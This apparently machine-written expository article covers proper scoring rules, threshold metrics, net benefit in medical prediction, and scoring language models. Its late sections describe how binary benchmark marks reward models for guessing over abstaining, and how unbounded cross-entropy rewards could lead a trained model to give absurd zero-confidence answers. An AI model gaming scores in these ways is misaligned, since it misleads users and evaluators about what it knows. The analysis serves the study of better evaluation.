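The certain forecaster wins with either of the first two limits but loses with the third, a common software default. Anyone who clips probabilities should therefore choose the limit before seeing the scores and publish both.

Flores and colleagues prove that clipping a strictly proper rule leaves it proper, but not strictly proper. If predictions are clipped to between 1% and 99%, a forecaster who believes 0.1% gets the same loss for saying 0%, 0.1% or 1%. A forecaster whose belief is between 1% and 99% still has a single best report.

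Capping the loss, unlike clipping the probabilities, makes the rule improper. Suppose the loss is capped at 4.605, the loss for giving 1% to what happened, and the probabilities aren't clipped. A forecaster who believes an event has a 2% chance has an expected loss of 0.098 if they report 2%. Reporting 0% gives a loss of zero if the event doesn't happen and 4.605 if it does, so the expected loss is only 0.02 × 4.605 = 0.092. Under this rule, anyone who believes the chance is below about 2.7% minimizes their expected loss by reporting 0%. Clipping avoids this by scoring a report of 0% as 1% whether or not the event happens.

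With several classes, raising the true class's probability to ε whenever it is lower, without rescaling the others, caps the loss. The resulting incentive to misreport is negligible when ε is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but not when ε is 1%.

### The proposal to replace accuracy in scikit-learn

In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, every classifier has a *score* function that reports accuracy and has no option for another metric. Lorentzen (2025) argued in *SLEP025*, a formal enhancement proposal dated 7 December, that this default had misled many researchers. The two main objections were that accuracy isn't strictly proper and that the function fixes the threshold at 50%. Lorentzen chose the Brier score instead, partly because cross-entropy can be infinite.

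Lorentzen proposed letting users name a metric when they call the function, warning them that the default would change, and finally replacing accuracy with the "D² Brier score". The warning period would last four minor releases, or about two years, instead of the usual two releases. The new default is a skill score:

D² = 1 − (model's Brier score) / (Brier score of the base rate).

The proposal gave several reasons for preferring this to log loss:

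- Some scikit-learn classifiers produce only labels. The Brier score can treat a label as a forecast of 0 or 1, but log loss would be infinite after the first mistake.
- D² is the same formula as R², the library's default score for models that predict quantities, so both kinds of model would have the same default.
- Dividing by the base rate's score removes the confusion between Brier scores that run from 0 to 1 and those that run from 0 to 2.

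Lorentzen also considered scoring each model by the loss it was trained on, but rejected this because users compare different kinds of models.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because D² ranks classifiers that produce only labels in the same order as accuracy does. The Brier score of such a classifier is its error rate. Finley's tornado forecasts would get a D² of −0.90, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado would get −0.02. The negative scores show that both do worse than always forecasting the base rate, which is not apparent from their accuracies of 96.6% and 98.2%. But the forecaster with no skill still scores higher. The proposal would have improved comparisons mainly between classifiers that report probabilities.

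The project rejected the proposal, and the published document gives no reasons. The library's developers had disagreed about default metrics in an earlier discussion, scikit-learn's *Add "scoring" argument to score*. The developer who opened it called the existing defaults "objectively bad and misleading" and wanted to remove them. Another argued that the library harmed people by not making them think about their metric. A third replied that beginners need something to start with, and that people forced to choose may not know where to begin reading and may move to an easier tool. The developers objected much less to letting users name a metric while keeping the default.

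The proposal listed removing the *score* function as an alternative, which would make every user choose. Removing it would also break existing programs and require users to write slightly more code.

### Three or more outcomes

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, a property called locality. With three or more possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper scoring rule with this property, a result Dawid credits to Bernardo's 1979 paper.

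A short calculation shows why. Let s(x) be the loss when the forecaster gave probability x to what happened, and assume that s is smooth. If the true probabilities are q₁, q₂ and q₃, moving a tiny amount of probability from the first outcome to the second changes the expected loss in proportion to

q₂ s′(q₂) − q₁ s′(q₁).

This must be zero at the honest report, or the forecaster could gain by moving probability between the two outcomes. So x s′(x) has the same value at q₁ and q₂. With three outcomes, q₁ and q₂ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1, so x s′(x) must be constant. If that constant is −k, then s(x) = −k ln x + c, which is cross-entropy apart from the scale k and the added constant c.

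With two outcomes, q₂ must equal 1 − q₁, so the condition only relates x to 1 − x. The Brier loss (1 − x)² meets it, because x s′(x) = −2x(1 − x) has the same value at x and 1 − x. Dawid shows that the result still holds if the loss may depend on which outcome occurred. This dependence can only add a fixed amount for each outcome, which no forecaster can influence.

The summed Brier score isn't local, meaning that it also depends on how a forecast divides probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. Suppose two mechanics each give 50% to the true cause of a fault. One splits the rest equally between two other causes, and the other puts it all on one of them. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.693, but their Brier scores are 0.375 and 0.5, so the second mechanic gets a larger penalty for concentrating the rest on one wrong cause. This penalty makes sense if someone might replace a part because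 of the 50% on the wrong cause, but not if the only question is how much probability each mechanic gave to the true one.

Cross-entropy and the Brier score ignore any natural order among the outcomes. Suppose heavy rain falls after two forecasters both gave it 30%. The first gave 60% to light rain and 10% to no rain, while the second gave 10% to light rain and 60% to no rain. Both have a cross-entropy of 1.204 and a Brier score of 0.86, although the first was closer because light rain is nearer to heavy rain than no rain is. The ranked probability score, which Machete mentions as another common choice, adds the squared errors in the probabilities of "at least light rain" and "heavy rain". It gives 0.50 to the first forecaster and 0.85 to the second. Waghmare and Ziegel describe its continuous version as the most popular score in meteorology for forecasts of quantities such as temperature.

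### Which rule measures the accuracy of beliefs?

Philosophers have debated a more abstract version of this choice, asking which rule measures how accurate a person's degrees of belief are, whether or not the person acts on them. James Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) used such measures to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

The argument rests on dominance. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 both that it will rain and that it won't. The Brier scores for the two beliefs add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. Changing both beliefs to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.50 in either case, so the original beliefs are less accurate whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti had already proved this kind of result for the Brier score. Predd and colleagues extended it in 2009 to every continuous strictly proper rule, provided the total score is a sum over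 the separate beliefs.

Strict propriety matters here. Under absolute error, which is improper, the original beliefs have a total error of 1 whether or not it rains, and no pair of beliefs that obeys the laws of probability does better in both cases. But the dominance argument works for both cross-entropy and the Brier score, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Richard Pettigrew's *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016) defends the Brier score with an argument from symmetry. If inaccuracy is a kind of distance, the distance from one set of beliefs to another should be the same in both directions. By Savage's result about symmetric divergences, only the Brier score meets this condition. The argument is weakest in assuming symmetry. Believing 1% when the right probability is 10% is a different mistake from believing 10% when it is 1%, and nothing in the idea of accuracy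 requires the two to be equally bad.

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis objected to the Brier score in 2016 because it can penalize someone for ruling out a false hypothesis. Suppose a detective gives three suspects probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%, and the first is guilty. The detective then learns that the third is innocent and rescales the other two probabilities to 17% and 83%. Cross-entropy improves from 2.303 to 1.792 because the guilty suspect's probability has risen, but the summed Brier score worsens from 1.22 to 1.39.

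This difference between the rules isn't clearly a fault in the Brier score, because the detective is now much more confident that an innocent person did it, and might arrest that person. The Brier score also doesn't discourage the detective from looking for evidence. Finding out whether the third suspect is guilty improves the detective's expected score from 0.58 to 0.17.

Ben Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) connects the debate to practical decisions. Schervish had shown that a proper rule adds up losses over many thresholds. Levinstein reads the weight on each threshold as a measure of how likely and how important decisions at that threshold are, so a score is the expected practical value of a person's beliefs. On this reading, people who face different decisions can have good reason to use different rules. The reading seems the most helpful one for choosing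 a metric, because users can often judge how likely and important their decisions are without settling the dispute about the nature of accuracy.

### Restricting the score to plausible cost ratios

Doctors often know roughly which thresholds matter, and they are seldom spread evenly from 0 to 1. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, consider surgery for a cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, while missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so a threshold of about 5% is reasonable. They compared tests, models and simple policies:

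| | Brier score | Cost-weighted loss at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Specific test: detects 50% of spread, clears 95% of other patients | 0.140 | 0.097 |
| Sensitive test: detects 95% of spread, clears 50% of other patients | 0.410 | 0.030 |
| Operate on nobody | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| Operate on everybody | 0.800 | 0.040 |
| Model that understates risk | 0.154 | 0.049 |
| Model that overstates risk | 0.171 | 0.040 |

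The last column follows from their figures for net benefit, which gives the same order at any one threshold. Within each pair, the option with the better Brier score is worse for these patients. The Brier scores for the two tests treat each result as a forecast of 0% or 100%. Using the actual risk after each result instead brings the scores much closer together, at 0.117 and 0.139, but the specific test still scores better.

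Assel and colleagues attribute this to prevalence. Most patients don't have the disease, so the Brier score favors a test that rarely raises false alarms, even when missing a case is far more harmful. They accept that it measures the overall quality of predictions, and have used it themselves while developing models, but they object to using it to decide which test or model doctors should adopt.

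Flores and colleagues restate the objection in terms of thresholds. The Brier score averages over every cost ratio, including many that no doctor would consider. In the lymph-node example, the specific test has the lower cost-weighted loss at every threshold above 20%, which is four fifths of the range, but none of those thresholds matter to a surgeon who operates at 5%.

Their remedy is to average only over a plausible range of cost ratios, from a to b. The calculation is simple:

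1. Clip every forecast to the range, so that anything below a becomes a and anything above b becomes b.
2. Compute the Brier score of the clipped forecasts.
3. Clip the outcomes in the same way, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b, and compute the Brier score that these would get as forecasts.
4. Subtract the second score from the first and divide by 2(b − a).

The result is the average cost-weighted loss between a and b. (The published theorem leaves out the 2.) For a range of 5% to 20%, the loss is 0.093 for the specific test and 0.059 for the sensitive one, so the sensitive test now ranks first, which suits the surgeon.

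Cross-entropy also has a restricted version, which replaces both Brier scores with cross-entropies and divides by the difference between the log-odds of b and a. The published formula has its signs reversed, so it gives negative losses. Both restricted scores are proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts on the same side of the range get the same loss. This is harmless for a surgeon whose threshold lies within the range, but it makes the scores a poor choice for public forecasts, whose users may have thresholds outside it.

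Flores and colleagues tried their scores on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors can prescribe the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but published thresholds vary between 1.66% and 3%. The researchers compared two logistic regressions with two versions of XGBoost, a program that builds boosted decision trees. They had modified one version to use a threshold of 2% during training:

| Model | Brier score | Cross-entropy | Restricted Brier score | Restricted cross-entropy |
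|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without breast density | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with breast density | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, modified | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The modified model is the worst on the ordinary scores and the best on the restricted ones, which shows that the choice of range can reverse a ranking. It is weaker evidence that the modified model is good. The other three models have identical restricted scores, probably because they put nearly every woman's risk below 1.66%. If about 2.6% of the women had cancer, as the Brier scores suggest, giving the drug to nobody would have a restricted cross-entropy of about 0.0154, and giving it to everybody would have one of about 0.0134, not much worse than the modified model's 0.0123.

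The cross-entropies suggest the same problem. With a base rate of 2.6%, giving every woman that probability would score about 0.12, better than all four models. The unmodified models therefore seem to have severely understated the risk, and recalibrating them before the comparison might have removed much of the modified model's advantage.

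## When to score decisions instead of probabilities

When all of a model's users act at the same known threshold, the most relevant score is the loss that results from the decisions they will make with it. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are useful largely because developers seldom know who will act on a model's probabilities, or at what threshold.

A threshold metric fits better than a proper scoring rule in three situations. First, users may know how much harm a false alarm and a miss would each do them, which determines the threshold. Second, the action may be built into the system. The owner of a smoke detector hears an alarm or silence and never sees a probability, so only false alarms and missed fires matter. Third, users may be able to act on only a fixed number of cases, like an inspector who has time for 50 restaurants.

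### Are the decisions linked, and is the threshold known?

In their critique of how researchers evaluate classifiers, Flores and colleagues choose a metric by asking two questions. Can users decide each case on its own, or does a quota link the decisions? And do the people choosing the model already know the threshold or quota?

| | Each case decided on its own | A quota links the cases |
|---|---|---|
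| **Not known yet** | Brier score, cross-entropy | AUC, area under the precision–recall curve |
| **Known** | Net benefit (accuracy if both mistakes cost the same) | Precision or recall among the top K cases |

Accuracy shares a cell with net benefit because it is the special case of equal costs, which rarely holds. In criminal sentencing, it treats a wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release. In prostate screening, a missed cancer can kill and unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Flores and colleagues point out that accuracy then implies that erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death. (It is half and not equally bad because, in their cost model, men whose cancer is found bear the side effects too.)

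With a quota, the choice of metric hardly matters. If a hospital has K intensive-care beds and h of the admitted patients need one, precision is h/K, recall is h divided by the number of patients who needed a bed, and K − h beds are wasted. All three depend only on h, so they rank models identically. Calibration doesn't matter either, because the hospital needs only the order of the patients. But this assumes that at least K patients would benefit. If only 12 patients have a probability of need above the cost ratio and the hospital fills 20 beds, eight of the admissions do more harm than good, and no metric computed on exactly 20 admissions can detect this.

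AUC suits decisions made under a quota whose size is not yet known. When people use it for independent decisions, AUC weights each threshold by how often the model reports a probability near that threshold. Flores and colleagues credit this result to David Hand. AUC therefore evaluates two models under different mixtures of costs, even on the same patients.

Flores and colleagues think that most real uses belong in the top left cell. This is a judgement, because their survey counted metrics rather than uses. Their view seems right for a model that many hospitals will download, but less so for a model built for a single clinic with an agreed threshold.

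Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, add that a model has no expected cost at all until someone says how its users will set the threshold. They compared two models over evenly spread cost ratios:

| How users set the threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By letting the costs fix the share of "yes" labels | 0.188 | 0.248 |

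Model A ranks cases better, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67, but its probabilities are poor, so it does much worse when users take them at face value. In the last row, only the order of the cases matters, and A has the lowest loss in the table. Accuracy corresponds to the first row, the Brier score to the second and AUC to the third.

Some decisions fit neither column, such as a mechanic's choice of which possible cause of a fault to check first. The mechanic checks causes one at a time and stops when the fault is found. If c is the cost of checking a cause and p is the probability that it is responsible, checking cause k before cause j has an expected cost of c_k + (1 − p_k)c_j. Comparing this with the reverse order shows that the cause with the higher p/c should come first. *Pandora's Regret* (Flores et al.) turns the expected cost of such a search into a strictly proper scoring rule.

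Suppose two mechanics each assign a 40% probability to the true fault. The first assigns 30% to each of two other causes, and the second assigns 60% to one of them. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.916. If the costs of the checks are independent and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the first mechanic can expect to spend 38% more than someone who goes straight to the fault, and the second 56% more. Across 597 models that classify medical images, the new score predicted diagnostic costs better than the standard metrics did.

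### From probabilities to net benefit

When cases are independent and the costs are known, the procedure is short:

1. Estimate probabilities, choosing the model by a proper scoring rule and recalibrating it if necessary.
2. Ask the users about costs, and set the threshold t at the cost ratio.
3. Count the hits, false alarms and misses on test cases, and report net benefit or total cost.
4. Do the same for acting on everybody and acting on nobody.

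Doctors can take the second step by answering a concrete question: how many unnecessary operations would they accept in order to operate properly on one more cancer? An answer of nine means a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations per cancer, respectively.

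Net benefit is the number of hits per case, minus a charge for false alarms:

NB = hits/n − (false alarms/n) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) sets how much an unnecessary operation counts against a correctly treated cancer. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine unnecessary operations cancel out one correctly treated cancer. Total cost makes the same trade-off but counts missed cancers instead of treated ones, with nine units for each missed cancer and one for each unnecessary operation.

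ADNEX at the 10% threshold makes a good worked example. Of the 894 women, 434 had cancer. The model sent 578 to advanced surgery, 414 of them correctly, so

NB = 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.443.

The counts below for the recalibrated version follow from its published recall and its specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it labelled "no".

| | Missed cancers | Unnecessary operations | Total cost | Net benefit | Accuracy |
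|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX | 20 | 164 | 344 | 0.443 | 79.4% |
| ADNEX, recalibrated | 7 | 269 | 332 | 0.444 | 69.1% |
| Advanced surgery for everybody | 0 | 460 | 460 | 0.428 | 48.5% |
| Advanced surgery for nobody | 434 | 0 | 3,906 | 0 | 51.5% |

Recalibration finds 13 more cancers but leads to 105 more unnecessary operations. Doctors who accept nine unnecessary operations per cancer found would accept 117 for 13 cancers, so the recalibrated version comes out slightly ahead. The gap is only about a third of its standard error, so the two versions are practically tied, despite the drop in accuracy.

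The more important comparison is with operating on everybody, which has a net benefit of 0.428. The original ADNEX improves on this by 0.014, about 2.7 standard errors. Per 1,000 women, that is equivalent to treating 14 more cancers with no extra unnecessary operations, or avoiding 130 unnecessary operations with no extra missed cancers. If a model's probabilities are badly wrong near the threshold, it can do worse than both operating on everybody and operating on nobody, and then using it does harm.

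Like the cost-weighted loss, net benefit is proper when t equals the cost ratio. Flores and colleagues convert the loss to net benefit by dividing it by 1 − t and subtracting the result from the prevalence. For ADNEX the loss is (0.1 × 164 + 0.9 × 20)/894 = 0.0385, and 0.485 − 0.0385/0.9 is again 0.443. The largest possible net benefit is the prevalence, so values from hospitals with different shares of cancer aren't comparable.

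Some researchers search the data for the threshold with the lowest total cost instead of setting it at the cost ratio. For the original ADNEX, that threshold is 6%, with a total cost of about 317. It is below 10% because the model understated the risks, and searching corrects for that. But 317 is somewhat optimistic, because the search used the same women as the evaluation.

### The threshold with the best F1 was the most expensive

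Baygin and colleagues tested several ways of setting a threshold on simulated data. One case in ten was an event, and a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. They chose each threshold on 2,000 validation cases and applied it to 2,000 new ones:

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Threshold | Misses per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | F1 | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 0.568 | 22 | 33.5 | 0.738 | 473.5 |
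| Default | 0.500 | 18 | 54 | 0.695 | 414.0 |
| Highest recall plus specificity | 0.415 | 11 | 88 | 0.643 | 308.0 |
| Lowest cost | 0.353 | 8 | 119.5 | 0.591 | 279.5 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 0.280 | 5 | 174 | 0.515 | 274.0 |

Ranking the rules by F1 reverses their ranking by cost. The F1 rule gave 86 fewer false alarms per 1,000 than the lowest-cost rule, but it missed 14 more events, and each missed event counts as much as 20 false alarms.

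The recall rule's total cost over the 2,000 test cases was 11 units lower than that of the rule designed for low cost. This difference is about half the cost of a single miss, so it means very little. A 95% recall target doesn't depend on the costs, and the same target could have led to a high total cost with another cost ratio.

With these costs the cost ratio is 1/21, or 4.8%, yet the thresholds with the lowest expected cost are all far higher. The scores in this simulation look like probabilities but aren't calibrated. The formulas that generated the data imply that a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of only 24%, and that the true probability reaches 4.8% at a score of 0.29. Recalibrating the scores and then using 1/21 would therefore put the threshold at 0.29 on the raw scores, with an expected cost of about 275. Applying 1/21 directly to the raw scores would label most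 cases "yes" and have an expected cost of about 718, more than any rule in the table. The cost ratio works as a threshold only when the probabilities are calibrated. Otherwise, it is safer to search for the threshold on validation data, as Baygin and colleagues did.

### Measures for medical prediction models

Van Calster and colleagues sorted their 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, at least in the weak sense. It should also describe either the statistical quality of the predictions or the value of the decisions, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and F1 alone meets neither. For a model that will support medical decisions, they recommend reporting four things:

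- AUC, for how well the model separates patients with and without the disease;
- a smoothed calibration plot, which shows observed frequencies against predicted probabilities;
- net benefit at every reasonable threshold, drawn as a "decision curve" next to the curves for treating everybody and nobody;
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for patients with and without the disease.

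They advise against accuracy, F1 and several similar measures computed at a threshold, and also against the area under the precision–recall curve. They accept precision and recall (sensitivity) as descriptive measures if precision is reported with negative predictive value and recall with specificity. They also object to requirements such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the threshold that meets them varies with the model and the patients, and so does the relative harm it implies for false positives and false negatives.

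Van Calster and colleagues class cross-entropy and the Brier score as neither discouraged nor essential. This is compatible with choosing models by cross-entropy, because they are mainly concerned with checking one finished model. For that task, doctors learn more from separate displays of discrimination and calibration than from a single average. They say that proper overall scores become more interesting when the task is to compare models.

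They argue most firmly that good statistics don't justify using a model. An AUC of 0.91 doesn't show that ADNEX improves surgery, while comparing the model with operating on everybody does at least address that question. They also reject the common argument that rare events call for F1 or the precision–recall curve. A disease's rarity depends on the patients, but the harm of missing it depends on the treatment, so a metric chosen because the disease is rare won't weigh that harm correctly. They don't settle the question for tasks in which correct negatives have no clear definition, such as finding lesions in a scan.

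### Answers that come without a probability

Language models usually answer a question or say that they don't know, without giving a probability. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, the confidence threshold for answering is zero. An answer with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know" whenever q is above zero.

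Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that marking that favours guessing over abstaining helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A random date would be right about once in 365 times, so guessing still scores better on average than abstaining, which earns zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

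They propose announcing a confidence target t with each question and marking as follows: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected mark for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is above t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but a penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two thirds.)

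This marking scheme is a form of net benefit. An answer is a "yes" label, a right answer is a hit and a wrong one is a false alarm, with the same exchange rate of t/(1 − t). The scheme is proper because a model can't do better than by acting on its true confidence. It isn't strictly proper because, at a target of 75%, models that are 76% and 99% sure both answer and get the same mark if they are right.

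Suppose two models have the same knowledge. The first answers 70 of 100 questions, gets 60 right, and abstains on the other 30. The second also guesses on those 30 and gets 6 of them right.

| Target t | Mark for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 66 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 50 | 32 |
| 0.75 | −3 | 30 | −36 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −30 | −240 |

The guesses were right 20% of the time, so they raise the score only at targets below 20%. At a target of 90%, even the cautious model answered too often.

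An evaluator can learn more by repeating the questions at several confidence targets. A model that answers at 60% and abstains at 70% behaves as if its confidence is between the two. Kalai and colleagues call it "behavioral calibration" when a model's answers and abstentions match its real chances of being right at every target. With suitable weights, the total score over all targets is a strictly proper scoring rule, for the same reason that the Brier score is.

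They offer a proof about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment in which changing the marking changed a model's behaviour. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) suggests that announcing a penalty isn't enough. As the penalty for errors rose, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, and it still helped predict which answers were right. But the models failed to abstain when they should have, and scored lower than they could have by following their own stated confidence. An evaluator who can get a stated probability would therefore do better to score that and apply any threshold afterwards.

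### Reading a hallucination rate

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge whose main score, the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This amounts to a confidence target of 50%. The launch paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), found that general ability was a poor guide to this score. Minimax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a broad intelligence index but guessed too much, while the older Llama 3.1 405B scored highly on the Omniscience Index.

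Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guessed when it couldn't answer a question correctly. Its latest figures vary widely. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

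A model that never answers has a rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model is reliable. The denominator, which is the number of questions a model doesn't answer correctly, also varies between models. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gives a wrong answer to 12% of all questions, while one that answers 40% correctly and has a rate of 25% gives a wrong answer to 15%. A model can improve its rate, like its precision, by withholding answers that were worth giving, so the rate needs to be read together with accuracy or the index.

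### Adding a Brier term to the training reward

The same incentives operate in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that almost all successful uses of this method for reasoning reward only the correctness of the answer. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge. They had models state a confidence p with each answer and changed the reward to

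y − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their experiments ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it.

The model now controls two things, its answer and its stated confidence. If an answer has probability q of being right, the model does best to state a confidence of q, because the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected reward is then q − q(1 − q) = q², which rises with q, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

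Damani and colleagues prove that other proper rules work too, provided they are bounded. Cross-entropy isn't, and the expected rewards show what goes wrong when it replaces the Brier term:

| Probability that the answer is right | Reward with the Brier score | Reward with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.311 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.193 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.089 |
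| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.575 |

With cross-entropy, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right scores −0.193 on average. It can score zero instead by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. The absurd answer scores better on average whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

A larger reward for being right shrinks the problem but does not always remove it. If a right answer earns w points and the model's answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is wq − H(q), where H is the rule's generalised entropy. For this to rise with q everywhere, w must be at least the slope of H at zero. That slope equals the extra loss for stating zero confidence in an answer that turns out to be right rather than wrong. It is 1 for the Brier score, so one point is just enough. It is infinite for cross-entropy,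 so no finite reward is enough. Even with five points per right answer, an absurd answer would have a higher expected reward than the model's best answer whenever the best answer had less than about a 1.8% chance of being right. Clipping the stated confidence to between 1% and 99% bounds cross-entropy, and a reward of about 4.6 points is then enough.
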